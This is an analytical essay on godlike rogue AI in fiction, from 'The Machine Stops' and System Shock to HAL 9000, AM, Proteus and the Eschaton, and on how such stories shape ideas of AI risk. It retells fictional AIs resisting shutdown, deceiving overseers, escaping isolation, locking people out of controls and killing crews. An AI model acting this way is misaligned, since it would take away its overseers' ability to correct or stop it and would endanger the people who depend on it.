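# Rogue AI as a god in popular fiction, and its effect on public ideas of AI risk

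## What the stories have in common

For more than a century, popular fiction has depicted artificial intelligences (AIs) that rule people as gods. In "The Machine Stops" (1909), the English novelist E. M. Forster imagined an underground society that worships the machine that feeds it. Later writers placed such AIs in spaceships and missile control rooms, and the idea later spread to television, film and video games. *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025) is a recent example. These works are part of a larger group of stories about rogue AI, meaning AI that acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it.

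Journalists, voters and officials now have to form a view of the risks from AI, and many of them probably met the idea in a film or a game before they read about it in a research paper. Companies that build chatbots also train them on very large collections of text, including fiction. Whether the stories have much effect on people or chatbots is an empirical question. To answer it, researchers need to specify which story they mean, because the best-known films differ more than their shared reputation suggests.

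The story of the machine god has three parts. The first is a claim to godhood, meaning that at some point the machine calls itself a god or people treat it as one. Mere awe at a clever computer does not count. The second is leverage, the machine's physical means of harming people, such as control of their air supply, weapons or networks. The third is a demand for submission. The machine wants living people to obey or worship it and makes them suffer if they refuse. A machine that kills people without wanting anything from them does not meet this condition, but one that forces people to obey does, even if it never offers terms.

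### SHODAN and Citadel Station

The game *System Shock* contains all three parts. Looking Glass Technologies, a studio in Cambridge, Massachusetts, developed it, and Origin Systems published it in September 1994. The player is a hacker alone on a research station near Saturn in 2072. The opponent is SHODAN (Sentient Hyper-Optimized Data Access Network), the computer that runs the station. A history of the game's making, *System Shock* (2021), describes how the player pieces the plot together from logs and e-mails, while SHODAN occasionally interrupts over the loudspeakers.

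SHODAN rebels only after a human has its ethics protocols shut down. In the introduction, as retold by the German technology news site heise online, the TriOptimum Corporation catches the hacker inside its network. Edward Diego, a TriOptimum executive, offers to drop the charges and provide an advanced neural implant if the hacker shuts down the protocols. Diego wants to hide an illegal experiment with a mutagenic virus, which SHODAN would report, according to *System Shock 1 Marathon Comparison Episode 0* (Lion O Cyborg, 2023), a fan's walkthrough that also transcribes the printed manual. The hacker does the job and then spends six months in a healing coma. SHODAN, free of its limits, re-examines its priorities and reaches new conclusions.

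The takeover looks at first like a series of faults. In a fan-written chronology on Fandom, a wiki host, SHODAN displays security codes on screens at random on 8 September and a day later refuses to compile the morality programs for the station's robots. The system administrator asks for a replacement computer, but within a day the administrator is off the station and the request goes no further. The manual then records a virus leak in the laboratories, many repair orders and a station-wide slowdown that no technician can explain.

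SHODAN's power comes from its job. TriOptimum installed it in January 2071 to regulate security and operations, and according to the letters in Lion O Cyborg's transcription, it can restrict access to elevators, doors and controls. The plot summary in Fandom's *System Shock* describes what this access allows. When a group of executives escapes in a detachable garden pod, SHODAN switches off the pod's life support and they die within hours. When a shuttle full of security troops approaches, the station's automatic guns destroy it, and two days later the crew discovers that SHODAN had sent the guns a signal milliseconds before they fired. The healing suites begin turning dead crew members into cyborgs, and a mining laser charges for a strike on Earth. Apart from the guns and the security force's robots, none of this equipment was installed as a weapon.

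SHODAN explicitly claims to be a god. In one message it speaks of shaping clay and crafting living things at will, pictures a throne room, and concludes, "God... the title suits me well." In the manual, it promises to "raze the cities of Earth and reform life in my image," a phrase that borrows from Genesis. One log, reproduced on BreezeWiki, a mirror of fan wikis, is an order to the cyborgs on the security level. In it, SHODAN calls them "My children" and the command bridge "my domain." SHODAN calls the hacker, by contrast, an insect.

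SHODAN's most famous line, in which it calls itself a "perfect, immortal machine," is not part of the 1994 game's story. *System Shock (1994)/Unused Messages*, The Cutting Room Floor's catalogue of material left in the game's files, traces the recording to the installer of the CD-ROM version, where it tested the sound card. The 1999 sequel used it in its introduction. The catalogue also lists two religious lines that players never encounter: a greeting to "the throne of God" and a cyborg's reference to "our Lord SHODAN." The writers evidently had more religious language than they used, and some of what people remember as the game's theology came later.

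SHODAN wants people to submit to it, but it never offers to spare them if they do. According to the manual, it announces on 13 October that it intends to control all life aboard the station. It surgically turns crew members into cyborgs that guard its corridors, and a hacker who dies before switching off the conversion machinery on a level ends the game as one of them. SHODAN looks forward to survivors on Earth who run, whimper and pray to it. Yet it tries the laser, then plans to release the virus, then tries to copy itself into Earth's computer network, all without offering Earth any terms. SF Encyclopedia's *System Shock* describes the aim as global domination, which seems right.

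The hacker wins by turning the station's equipment against SHODAN, firing the laser into the station's own shields, jettisoning the pod that holds the virus, blowing up four antennas to stop SHODAN from copying itself, and setting the reactor to destroy the station. The hacker then destroys SHODAN in a last fight inside the computer network. According to Fandom, the designers had considered a more realistic version of the hacking that would have let the player restore SHODAN's ethical constraints, but Origin judged the system too complicated. The 2023 remake ends with the player restoring them.

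SHODAN's apparent omnipotence partly solved a design problem, so it is unclear how far it expresses an idea about computers. The designers disliked the scripted conversations of earlier games. In Rock Paper Shotgun's oral history *System Shock*, the producer, Warren Spector, recalls that they solved this by killing everyone, so that there were no conversations. With the crew dead, SHODAN became the main voice on the station. Rock Paper Shotgun's *voices in your ear* argues that its ability to talk is itself a display of power, and reads the whole game as a slow attack on SHODAN's belief in its own divinity, one security camera at a time. Doug Church, who led the project, did not claim that the plot was original. In *System Shock* he doubts that it would have sold as a novel, and the history points out that audiences had been watching heroes defeat deranged computers since the original *Star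 Trek*. The game is a good example of these stories because it combines parts that were already familiar.

### Uprisings and kindly rulers

Robot uprising stories resemble these, but their machines want people dead rather than submissive. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot," artificial workers revolt and kill nearly all of humanity. In *The Terminator* (1984), the American military's defence network, Skynet, starts a nuclear war and then hunts the survivors. It keeps a few prisoners alive to load corpses, but surrender would not stop it. Unlike extermination, a demand for submission makes sense only if the machine has some use for living people, and it leaves them a choice, however bad.

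The benevolent ruling machine runs human affairs for human benefit, and people mostly accept it. The standard example is Isaac Asimov's Multivac, a computer that holds great political power in several of his stories. Such a machine may control everything without threatening anyone. The boundary with this type is less clear than the boundary with the uprising. In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots follow the directive "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm" so thoroughly that they forbid almost every activity and alter the brains of people who remain unhappy. The robots mean well, but people cannot refuse them. How a machine treats people who refuse it is a better test than its stated motive, and by that test Williamson's robots do demand submission, although they never pose as gods.

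Thirteen works, dated by first publication or release, show how unevenly the parts occur.

| Year | Work | Claim to godhood | Leverage | Demand for submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1909 | "The Machine Stops" (E. M. Forster) | Yes: people worship the Machine | Yes: air, food, light | Partly: the society punishes unbelievers |
| 1947 | "With Folded Hands" (Jack Williamson) | No | Yes: robots run all daily life | Yes: in the name of safety |
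| 1954 | "Answer" (Fredric Brown) | Yes: the computer declares itself God | Yes: a lightning bolt | No |
| 1956 | "The Last Question" (Isaac Asimov) | Yes: the computer creates a universe | No | No |
| 1966 | *Colossus* (D. F. Jones) | No: worship comes in a sequel | Yes: nuclear missiles | Yes |
| 1966 | *Destination: Void* (Frank Herbert) | Yes | Yes: the ship that carries the crew | Yes: worship |
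| 1967 | "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (Harlan Ellison) | Yes: the narrator likens the computer AM to God | Yes: the survivors' whole environment | No: it wants their suffering |
| 1967 | *Star Trek*, "The Apple" | Yes: villagers worship the machine Vaal | Yes: storms, a hold on the orbiting ship | Yes: offerings and obedience |
| 1968 | *2001: A Space Odyssey* | No | Yes: doors, life support | No |
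| 1984 | *The Terminator* | No | Yes: missiles, armed robots | No |
| 1994 | *System Shock* | Yes | Yes: the entire station | Yes: imposed by force |
| 2007 | *Portal* | No | Yes: a sealed laboratory, poison gas | Yes: the player must complete its tests |
| 2025 | *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* | Partly: a doomsday cult follows the AI | Yes: nuclear arsenals | Partly: it wants one man's help to reach a shelter |

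Only *Destination: Void*, "The Apple" and *System Shock* clearly have all three parts. The works were chosen deliberately, so they don't show how common the full pattern is across the genre, but several of the most cited cases lack at least one part. HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001*, has only leverage. It kills most of the crew because it believes they endanger the mission, and it asks nobody to revere it. Colossus issues orders to the whole world in the first novel, but without involving religion. AM has the powers of a cruel god over five captives, but it wants revenge on them, which obedience would not satisfy. Leverage is missing only from "The Last Question," where the computer has no quarrel with anyone.

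### Terms from AI research

The systems that researchers worry about today are built differently from SHODAN. A language model is an AI system that developers first train to predict text, a stage called pretraining. The model guesses the next word or word fragment in a passage, and a program adjusts the numbers inside the model to make the right answer slightly more likely. Repeating this over an enormous body of writing produces a model that can continue almost any text plausibly. That writing includes news, manuals, computer code and forum arguments, as well as novels, film scripts and plot summaries. Further training shapes the model into an assistant that answers questions and declines some requests. Chatbots run on such models, and so do software agents, which are programs in which a model takes actions such as running code or sending messages.

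In *System Shock*, the hacker's first act is to switch off SHODAN's ethics, which are a set of protocols. A language model has no separate ethics file to delete. Its restraint comes from training, which changes numbers throughout the model, and from filters that developers place around it. People can weaken both, so the scene is somewhat plausible, though the mechanism is different.

Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. While SHODAN hides Diego's records, it is doing what he wants, so the problem is misuse, in which a person puts a working system to a bad purpose. SHODAN becomes misaligned once it starts to pursue plans that neither Diego nor TriOptimum intended. A system can be misaligned without hating humans, having delusions of grandeur or even being aware. A program that pursues the wrong target in a routine office task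 is misaligned too.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems. It can happen suddenly or gradually, and on Citadel it happens gradually. The administrator's request for a replacement fails in September, while the crew still thinks the trouble is a series of faults. After the guns destroy the shuttle in October, the head of flight-deck maintenance tries to disconnect the local processors, and a maintenance robot stops him. By then SHODAN has also locked the crew out of the critical programs. The crew would have been just as helpless without SHODAN's speech about being God.

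Critical infrastructure means the systems a society depends on, such as power, water, communications and hospitals. Citadel Station is a small society, and one computer controls all of its infrastructure. On Earth, various companies and public bodies run these systems, so an AI system would need access to many of them before it had anything like SHODAN's leverage over a whole population.

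## How a machine becomes a god in fiction

SHODAN declares itself a god partway through a campaign of murder and surgery. Another fictional machine does so seconds after someone switches it on, and a third asks people to worship it and leaves them to work out what that means. Sometimes a computer has such complete power over people that they compare it to a god themselves. In one early story, robots worship a piece of equipment that has no mind.

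### "Answer"

Fredric Brown's "Answer" (1954) is less than a page long. Dwar Ev solders the last connection in a circuit joining the computers of 96 billion inhabited planets. He throws the switch, and his colleague Dwar Reyn asks the combined machine whether there is a God, a question no single computer has been able to answer. "Yes, now there is a God," it replies. Dwar Ev leaps for the switch, and a bolt of lightning from a cloudless sky strikes him down and fuses the switch shut.

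The claim depends on the word "now," which dates God's existence from the moment Dwar Ev closed the circuit. The computer treats a question about faith as a question about what the universe currently contains.

Brown gives no motive for the lightning. *Encounters with Emergent Deities* (Hipple, 2020), which reprints the whole story, leaves open whether the act is cruel or merely expedient, and notes that the machine's first actions protect its own existence. Hipple also expects the surviving witnesses to start appeasing it at once. They might, but the story ends before anyone worships it. Brown's god has no doctrine, and all it wants from people is that they not switch it off.

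### What Ship wants

In Frank Herbert's *Destination: Void* (1966, after a magazine version in 1965), the machine becomes a god only at the end of the novel. The starship Earthling carries three thousand frozen colonists and a crew of four toward Tau Ceti. *Frank Herbert* (O'Reilly, 1981) explains that the ship's planners designed it to fail. Tau Ceti has no habitable planet, and only the chaplain-psychiatrist, Raja Flattery, knows this. The planners want the crew to build an artificial consciousness and believe that people will do it only if their lives depend on it. The three living brains that should have steered the ship go mad and die, and other equipment malfunctions by design. The crew can either make the computer conscious or slow down and spend generations on the journey.

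The engineer, John Bickel, has no definition of consciousness and decides he does not need one. Nobody can write instructions for every danger the ship might meet, so he adds circuits that block some signals at random, which forces the computer to judge from incomplete information. He tries to give it a sense of guilt by letting it kill an animal embryo to complete a search for information about death. Finally, he links it to his own brain to copy whatever he has left out.

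The computer says that the universe has no center and shuts itself off. Flattery, convinced that the computer is too dangerous, presses a hidden self-destruct button, which wakes it. In O'Reilly's reading, it becomes conscious because it now has its own death to prevent. It instantly moves the ship to Tau Ceti, turns a raw planet there into a paradise, and tells the crew, "You must decide how you will worship Me."

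Taken alone, that ending sounds like a tyrant's first decree. According to Fantasy Literature, Herbert revised parts of the novel that he thought dated, and the new version appeared in 1978. The sequel, *The Jesus Incident* (1979), written with the poet Bill Ransom, reopens the question of whether the computer is a tyrant. The computer is now called Ship, and its demand has become a pun, "WorShip." In the opening chapter, which the science fiction publisher Baen has put online, Flattery wakes from frozen sleep and remembers that the crew never found an answer that satisfied Ship, although they learned a great deal about fear. He has never been sure whether Ship resembles God or Satan.

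By this time generations of humans have turned the demand into dogma. They plead with Ship and then rebel against it, and Ship ignores both, according to a later chapter of O'Reilly's *Frank Herbert*. The current chaplain-psychiatrist, Morgan Oakes, uses other people's belief and disbelief to gain power. Ship has replayed human history many times, hoping for a better result, and is tired of it. As a last attempt before destroying humanity, it puts a chosen group on a poisonous planet called Pandora. A poet, Kerro Panille, gets through to Ship because he neither begs nor resists. He eventually explains that Ship only wanted people to "find our own humanity and live up to it." Ship leaves once the settlers stop trying to conquer Pandora and adapt to it.

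Ship uses "worship" to mean something close to growing up, but the humans hear a call for ritual and obedience. Their misunderstanding is understandable, because Ship arrived with miracles, badly frightened its makers, and intends to exterminate everyone if the lesson fails. Under those conditions, an instruction to become free looks much like any other order. Herbert may have wanted this to be uncomfortable. O'Reilly finds in his novels the idea that religion is a human adaptation to uncertainty, and that science becomes a religion when people use it to hide from the unknown, creating a false god that turns on its worshippers. O'Reilly thinks less of the sequel as a story, and complains that the rescue on Pandora has a deus ex machina quality, with Ship hanging in the sky overhead.

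### AM and its captives

Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) likens a computer to God through biblical imagery rather than a creed. The United States, the Soviet Union and China each build an underground computer to manage a world war too complicated for people. One of the computers becomes conscious, joins with the others, and kills everyone except four men and a woman. When the story opens, it has kept these five alive and tortured them for 109 years. Its name, AM, began as an abbreviation, but the computer now takes it as the verb in "I think, therefore I am." The name may also remind readers of Exodus, where God tells Moses that his name is "I AM." AM evidently knows Exodus, because it appears to its starving captives as a burning bush when it gives them permission to hunt a monstrous bird.

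Ted, the narrator, cannot decide what AM is. He calls it "God as Daddy the Deranged," but elsewhere insists that it was never God, only a machine. He reasons that people gave AM a mind but nothing to do with it, and that it hates them because it cannot go anywhere or belong anywhere. The ending supports his second view, because AM can keep people alive for a century but cannot bring back the dead. Ted and Ellen kill the other three captives with spears of ice, and Ted then kills Ellen. AM takes revenge by turning Ted into a soft, mouthless creature that cannot kill itself.

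Cyberdreams released a game version in 1995, with Ellison as co-writer and as the voice of AM. Rupcic (2024), in *Deus ex Machina*, compares the game's AM with Dorothy, the computer in the horror game *Galerians* (1999). Dorothy asks the two scientists who built her why she should serve inferior beings. They answer that she must obey her creators, just as humans must accept the authority of the God who created them. Dorothy concludes that she would be owed obedience too if she became a creator, so she breeds a race of superhumans to be their god and kills the scientists. In Rupcic's account, AM also tries to produce new humans but fails because Ellen seems unable to have children.

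The comparison works better for Dorothy than for AM. Rupcic first describes both as machines that come to believe they are gods, but later allows that AM does not explicitly think of itself as one. The later statement fits Ellison's story, in which AM enjoys using divine imagery but the man it is torturing is the one who talks of God.

### A robot's religion

The god in Isaac Asimov's "Reason" (1941) makes no claims. Two engineers, Gregory Powell and Michael Donovan, work on a space station that beams solar energy to the planets. They assemble QT-1, or Cutie, a new kind of robot meant to run the station without people, but Cutie does not believe they made it. In the podcast episode *Asimov and Reason*, McKinnon reads the story aloud and calls it relevant to present-day fears of superintelligent AI.

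Cutie starts from the one thing it is sure of, that it exists because it thinks. The engineers are soft, burn food inefficiently, and fall unconscious at regular intervals, while Cutie is strong and always awake. It takes as self-evident that no being can create another superior to itself, so the engineers cannot have made it, and its real maker must be more powerful than Cutie. Since everyone on the station serves the energy converter, Cutie decides that this is its maker and names it the Master. In its account, the Master made humans first because they were easiest to make, then simple robots, and finally Cutie, to replace the humans.

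Donovan and Powell laugh. Soon afterwards Donovan finds the other robots on their knees in the engine room. "There is no Master but the Master, and QT-1 is his prophet," they tell him. Geraci (2007) points out in *Robots and the Sacred in Science and Science Fiction* that the line directly parallels the Islamic profession of faith. Donovan spits at the machinery, and Cutie bars both men from the control room for sacrilege.

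Evidence does not change Cutie's belief in the Master. In the quotations on UNC Charlotte's course page *Rationalism vs. Empiricism*, Cutie dismisses the stars as optical illusions and the station's books as stories that the Master gave to creatures too weak to reason. When the engineers build another robot in front of it, Cutie replies that they have only assembled existing parts. Powell concludes that anyone can prove anything by logic if they choose the right assumptions.

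When an electron storm hits, Powell expects it to knock the energy beam off target and burn part of Earth. Cutie holds the beam steady, believing that it is keeping dials where the Master wants them. Powell decides the theology does not matter and plans to send future robots of the same model to Cutie for training.

Asimov's robots obey built-in laws. The first forbids them to harm people or let people come to harm, and the second requires them to obey people unless that conflicts with the first. Geraci explains the mutiny by this ranking, since the station runs better if Cutie ignores the engineers, and a well-run station protects more people than obedience would. The religion gives Cutie a reason for doing what the laws already compel it to do. Asimov avoids a harder case by making the Master's supposed wishes coincide exactly with what Earth needs and having the dials show everything that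 matters. If safety had depended on something the dials didn't record, Powell would have had no argument that Cutie would accept.

### Divine attributes as engineering

Traditional theology describes God as knowing everything, being everywhere, and having unlimited power. Writers usually give a machine these qualities by extending equipment that already exists. The machine's knowledge comes from sensors. When Bickel joins his mind to the ship's computer in *Destination: Void*, he feels gases move atom by atom and hears colors, in a passage that O'Reilly quotes. The machine can be everywhere because it spreads through networks. In William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984), two AIs merge with each other and with the worldwide computer network, and the result is "effectively omniscient and omnipresent," in Geraci's words. Dorothy spreads by absorbing the computer systems around her. The machine's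 power comes from what it controls, such as the station for SHODAN or the weather for *Star Trek*'s Vaal.

Sensors give a machine only part of a god's omniscience, because it may collect a great deal of data and still understand very little. Dorothy cannot make sense of her own "children," the Galerians, because she does not grasp human passion. In another *Star Trek* episode, "The Return of the Archons," a computer called Landru has ruled a society for about six thousand years when Captain Kirk persuades it that it is harming its people, and it destroys itself. An all-knowing ruler would already have known about the harm. Knowledge does not imply concern, either. In an interview about a later novel, which O'Reilly quotes, Herbert suggested that a higher mind might be aware of every falling sparrow and not care.

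A network is present only where it has equipment, which people can smash, as the player does with SHODAN's cameras. AM fills the planet but cannot leave it, which is partly why it is so angry.

Unlimited power is the hardest divine trait to explain in technical terms. Brown says that his circuit combines the knowledge of all the galaxies, but he never mentions a device for throwing lightning. Ship crosses interstellar space in an instant and makes a planet habitable, and no amount of sensors or cable would explain either feat. Hipple applies Arthur C. Clarke's rule that a sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic. The rule describes how the event looks to a witness, but it doesn't explain how a computer that thinks could also produce lightning. In these scenes the author stops giving the machine's powers a technical basis and writes a miracle. Ellison is stricter with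 AM, whose limits decide the plot.

The God of the monotheistic religions has no maker, an attribute that engineering cannot give a computer. Cutie denies having human makers. Dorothy accepts that she has makers and sets out to outrank them. AM resents its makers for creating it, and Brown's computer strikes down the man who switched it on. Ship, which has the most grandiose manner, comes closest to treating its origins as unimportant, and Herbert's humans get into trouble partly because they have forgotten that they built it.

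### Why writers use religion

Geraci, a historian of religions, takes the religious language he uses for machines in fiction from the German theologian Rudolf Otto. In *The Idea of the Holy* (1917), Otto argued that people who encounter the divine feel dread and attraction at once. The dread, which he called the *mysterium tremendum*, is a response to something overwhelming and wholly unlike ourselves. The attraction, the *fascinans*, comes from the promise of salvation. Geraci finds the same mixture in stories about AI, in which machines offer leisure, safety and sometimes immortality but also threaten to replace or kill people.

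Geraci's best example is the last story in Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950). Computers called the Machines run the world economy for everyone's benefit, and they quietly push people who distrust them out of positions of responsibility. One character calls this horrible and another calls it wonderful, and Geraci thinks both are right. In Gibson's sequels to *Neuromancer*, AIs present themselves as gods of Vodou, a religion with roots in West Africa, and reward their followers with knowledge and power.

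Geraci was responding to a dispute about Cog, a humanoid robot torso at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The theologian Anne Foerst had suggested that people felt both fear and fascination in front of it. Two critics objected that she had no evidence and that nobody feels that way about R2-D2, the cheerful robot in *Star Wars*. Geraci answered with a survey of novels and films, which shows what novelists and directors imagine but is at best indirect evidence of how visitors react to a machine in a laboratory. He chose the works himself, and he says that the pattern is Western and does not cover all science fiction.

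A mixture of fear and attraction is also very common. Geraci finds it in a bounty hunter's desire for an android in Philip K. Dick's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* (1968), where nobody treats the android as a god. Otto's mixture fits Gibson's gods and, to a degree, Herbert's Ship, whose planet really is a paradise. The crueler machines inspire only dread, since AM offers its captives nothing they could want and Brown's computer promises nothing to anyone. Geraci partly concedes this, noting that in science fiction, unlike in Otto, the promise never outweighs the threat.

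Hipple also draws on Otto, but his explanation is about the audience. He argues that people tend to submit to overwhelming power and that science fiction explores this tendency. In the original *Star Trek*, a god is in practice any will that people cannot straightforwardly dispute, whether it belongs to a computer, a disembodied alien or the actual Apollo, who demands worship in one episode. As a real example of how readily people see a mind in a machine, Hipple describes ELIZA, a 1960s program that turned users' typed remarks into questions. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, reported that some users insisted it understood them even after he had explained that it did not. However, ELIZA had no power over anyone, and believing that a program understands you is very different from worshipping it.

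Hipple's definition would also make any successful dictator a god, and some readers think these stories are really about dictators. The case is strong for AM, which Ellison explicitly derives from a Cold War that turned into a world war. Hipple himself connects the missile computer Colossus with the fear that a human mistake would start a nuclear war. Herbert's story is political too. In the chapter from Baen, Flattery recalls that the crew and colonists were clones, whom the project's directors regarded as flesh to use up in distant explosions. UNC Charlotte compares Cutie's reasoning that the better should give the orders with American exceptionalism. The critic Darko Suvin, whom Hipple quotes and disagrees with, went furthest. He wanted science fiction to be a rational critique of capitalism and thought that importing religion into it produced only private myths and fairy tales.

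The political reading explains the weapons and the orders well. It explains the hymns less well, since a story about tyranny doesn't need them, and the first Colossus novel has none. It also fits "Answer" poorly, because that story contains no government or policy. The religious readings do little to explain why the machine so often starts out as military or corporate property. The two kinds of reading are compatible, because human rulers claimed to be gods long before anyone built a computer. Religion seems to explain most of "Answer" and "Reason," while war explains most of Ellison's story.

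### The Eschaton

The British writer Charles Stross imagines a machine that has the powers of a god but denies being one. In the backstory of his novel *Singularity Sky* (2003), an AI called the Eschaton emerges from Earth's computer networks in the twenty-first century and abruptly moves about nine-tenths of the population to planets around other stars. It leaves a message telling humanity that it is not their God, that it is descended from them, and that it exists in their future. It then orders them, "Thou shalt not violate causality within my historic light cone," and adds a threat.

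The Eschaton forbids anyone to use time travel to interfere with the events that led to its existence. The novel's faster-than-light ships make this possible, and someone who altered the past could prevent the Eschaton from existing. It responds to attempts with enormous violence and otherwise mostly leaves people alone. Ship uses the word "worship" to mean self-reliance, while the Eschaton phrases a safety rule in the language of the King James Bible and is open about the rule being for its own protection.

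By Hipple's *Star Trek* standard, the Eschaton is a god whatever it says, because nobody can dispute its will. The characters generally treat it as something between a law of physics and a hostile great power. Governments plan around it, and in *Singularity Sky* an admiralty sends its fleet on a route through time, hoping to stay just inside the rule. The sequel, *Iron Sunrise* (2004), introduces the real zealots, members of a totalitarian movement called the ReMastered who want to get rid of the Eschaton and build a god of their own.

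## How the machine gets control of air, weapons and networks

Unlike the Eschaton, most machines in these stories have fairly ordinary powers, which people gave them before anyone saw a danger. The stories usually follow four steps. First, people hand a vital function to the machine because it does the work better or with less effort. Then somebody removes the manual way of doing the job, or everyone forgets it. Vacuum, rock or locked doors keep people from leaving. Finally, the machine turns the function against the people who depend on it.

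SHODAN's takeover of Citadel Station follows this sequence closely. Other stories skip a step or handle it in an unexpected way, which changes the kind of threat they describe.

### The underground society of "The Machine Stops"

*The Machine Stops* (Forster, 1909) depicts people who have delegated nearly everything to a worldwide Machine. Each person lives alone in a small hexagonal room underground. Buttons summon food, clothing, baths and a bed, and the Machine also supplies air, light and medicine and carries their conversations. Vashti, a lecturer, knows several thousand people but goes months without meeting any of them in person. She owns one book, the Book of the Machine, which lists the button to press for every contingency, and she kisses it when she is alone.

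In Forster's "The Machine Stops", no particular person gives the Machine this control. A Central Committee announces each new stage, but Forster writes that it is no more the cause than kings were of the wars of their time. The Committee yields to pressure from a source nobody can identify, and people call the result progress.

People lose their alternatives to the Machine one at a time. The first is physical strength, because the authorities kill infants who promise to be muscular. When a passenger drops his Book on the way to an airship, the floor does not lift it back to him, and he feels his arm muscles instead of picking it up. Nobody understands the whole Machine any more, because the engineers who did are dead and each of their successors has mastered only part of the directions they left. Then the authorities abolish the respirators that people need to breathe on the surface. A few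 lecturers complain that they can no longer see their subjects firsthand, but they soon find that they can compile a lecture on the sea from earlier ones.

Belief helps keep people inside. Vashti tells her son, Kuno, that anyone who breathes the outer air dies at once, and the worst legal penalty, called Homelessness, is exposure to it. Kuno climbs out through an old ventilation shaft and loses his respirator. He survives until after nightfall in a grassy hollow filled with air that has escaped from below. He insists that people live on the surface, but Vashti thinks he is mad.

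Kuno's capture may be only a repair, though it looks like the Machine attacking a rebel. The long white worms that crawl out of the shaft and drag him down belong to the Mending Apparatus. They also take brushwood, ferns and everything else that is loose, as a repair device might if it could not tell a man from debris. The threat of Homelessness comes from the Committee, which is made up of people. Even in anger, Kuno accuses the Machine only of indifference when he says that it would let humans die if it could work without them. The Machine has no will, so the fourth step never quite happens, and the society dies because the Machine wears out.

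The first signs of breakdown are sighing noises in the music, mouldy fruit and foul bathwater. Vashti complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus and threatens to go to the Central Committee, but learns that such complaints must go through the committee she is complaining about. People get used to each defect. When the beds fail all over the world, the committee admits that the Mending Apparatus needs mending, and a popular lecturer urges everyone to wait patiently for its recovery. Worship makes the danger worse here, because believers treat a breakdown as a test of loyalty. Late in the crisis, the inhabitants of Sumatra are asked to learn how the central power station in France works.

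Communications stop without warning, then the light fades and the air goes bad. Forster doesn't say how long people survive, but he describes the end as one continuous scene, which suggests hours rather than days. The door of Vashti's room still opens because it turns on a simple hinge that isn't connected to the power station. Outside, people fight over the bells that used to summon trains, and some scream for respirators.

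### HAL 9000 and the ship

Unlike Vashti, who cannot live without the Machine, an astronaut in *2001: A Space Odyssey* survives the removal of HAL 9000. HAL has power over the crew because it runs the equipment that keeps them alive. It operates the doors, airlocks and small work pods of *Discovery One*, a ship bound for Jupiter, and monitors three crew members in hibernation. The other two, Dave Bowman and Frank Poole, are awake.

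The mission's planners gave HAL all this control before launch. They also told HAL the real purpose of the voyage and ordered it to keep this from Bowman and Poole. The film leaves HAL's motives ambiguous. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same year, HAL cannot reconcile keeping the secret with its general duty to report information accurately, and reasons that it won't have to lie to the crew if they are dead.

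A late-1965 draft of the screenplay, *2001 A Space Odyssey*, differs from the finished film but shows in more detail how the crew delegates control to the ship's computer, HAL. HAL predicts that a unit in the ship's antenna will fail. Before going out in a pod to replace it, Poole asks HAL to check the airlock doors and, once they are secure, to pump the air out of the pod bay. After fitting the new unit, he asks HAL whether it works. HAL has therefore reported the fault, controlled Poole's exit and approved his repair. The men have separate test equipment, but when it finds nothing wrong with the old unit, even at 100 percent overload, Poole first suspects the equipment.

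When HAL repeatedly predicts the same failure, Bowman proposes disconnecting it from the ship's operations and flying under the control of a computer on Earth. He accepts the risk from the signal delay, which is about half an hour each way. Mission Control replies that it will begin a feasibility study of how to transfer control, but the transmission cuts out mid-sentence. Apparently nobody had worked out before launch how to fly the ship without HAL. Bowman then asks HAL for manual control so that he can aim the antenna. HAL grants it, but because the override depends on HAL's consent, it would be of little use against HAL.

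In the film, the two men go into a pod to discuss disconnecting HAL where it cannot hear them, but it reads their lips through the window. HAL uses a pod to kill Poole outside the ship, and Bowman goes after him in another pod without his helmet. While Bowman is away, HAL switches off the life support of the three hibernating crew members, and it then refuses to let him back in. *2001*, a commentary on the University of Southern California's Scalar platform, points out that HAL says nothing as it watches the three die, while the life-support warnings beep. The commentary interprets Bowman's nearly silent disconnection of HAL as a deliberate mirror of that scene.

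The sleepers, the most dependent people aboard because they cannot wake up, move or argue, die within minutes. Bowman uses the pod's arms to open an emergency airlock. He then blows off the pod's door and has a few seconds to cross the gap without a helmet and let air back into the airlock. In the novel, HAL instead empties the ship of air, and Bowman survives by reaching an emergency chamber with its own oxygen and a spare suit.

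The ship's designers provided backups, and in both versions one of them saves a man's life. But HAL could switch off all of the sleepers' life support. Once Bowman is inside, he can enter the room that contains HAL's circuits and remove them one module at a time, and the ship remains habitable afterwards.

### The automated house in *Demon Seed*

In Donald Cammell's 1977 film of Dean Koontz's 1973 novel *Demon Seed*, Alex Harris builds a supercomputer, Proteus IV, for corporate sponsors, and within days it develops a treatment for leukemia. Harris has filled his home with voice-activated computers, and his estranged wife, Susan, still lives there. Proteus asks for a terminal through which it can study people, then asks when it will get out of its box, and Harris switches off the communications link.

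According to the *Demon Seed* entry in the online *Encyclopedia of Science Fiction*, all of Proteus's terminals go dead except one, left on by mistake in Harris's house. The review site Frame Rated places it in the basement laboratory. From there Proteus takes over Alfred, the system that runs the house, and Joshua, a mechanical arm on a motorized wheelchair. It closes the shutters, locks the doors and cuts off Susan's contact with the outside. When one of Harris's colleagues calls to check on her, Proteus shows him an imitation of Susan, and he goes away reassured. When he returns later, Proteus kills him with a machine it has built in the basement.

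In *Demon Seed*, Harris gives a domestic system control of the doors in his house for convenience, and Proteus takes over that system. A complete list of the laboratory's connections would have prevented this, and a latch that Susan could open by hand might have too. Harris secures the house but not the laboratory. The synopsis in TCM's *Demon Seed*, on the Turner Classic Movies site, describes Proteus as escaping its isolation there.

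Survival time barely matters in this setting, because the house has ordinary air and Susan could live there indefinitely or leave if its computers failed. Proteus keeps her alive for more than a month because it wants her to bear its child. It could force the pregnancy on her, but it also wants her to love the child, and controlling the locks cannot make her do that. Susan is a child psychologist, and Proteus threatens one of her patients, a girl, and reminds Susan of her own dead daughter until she gives in. Time pressure falls mainly on Proteus, since Frame Rated points out that it knows its owners are preparing to shut it down.

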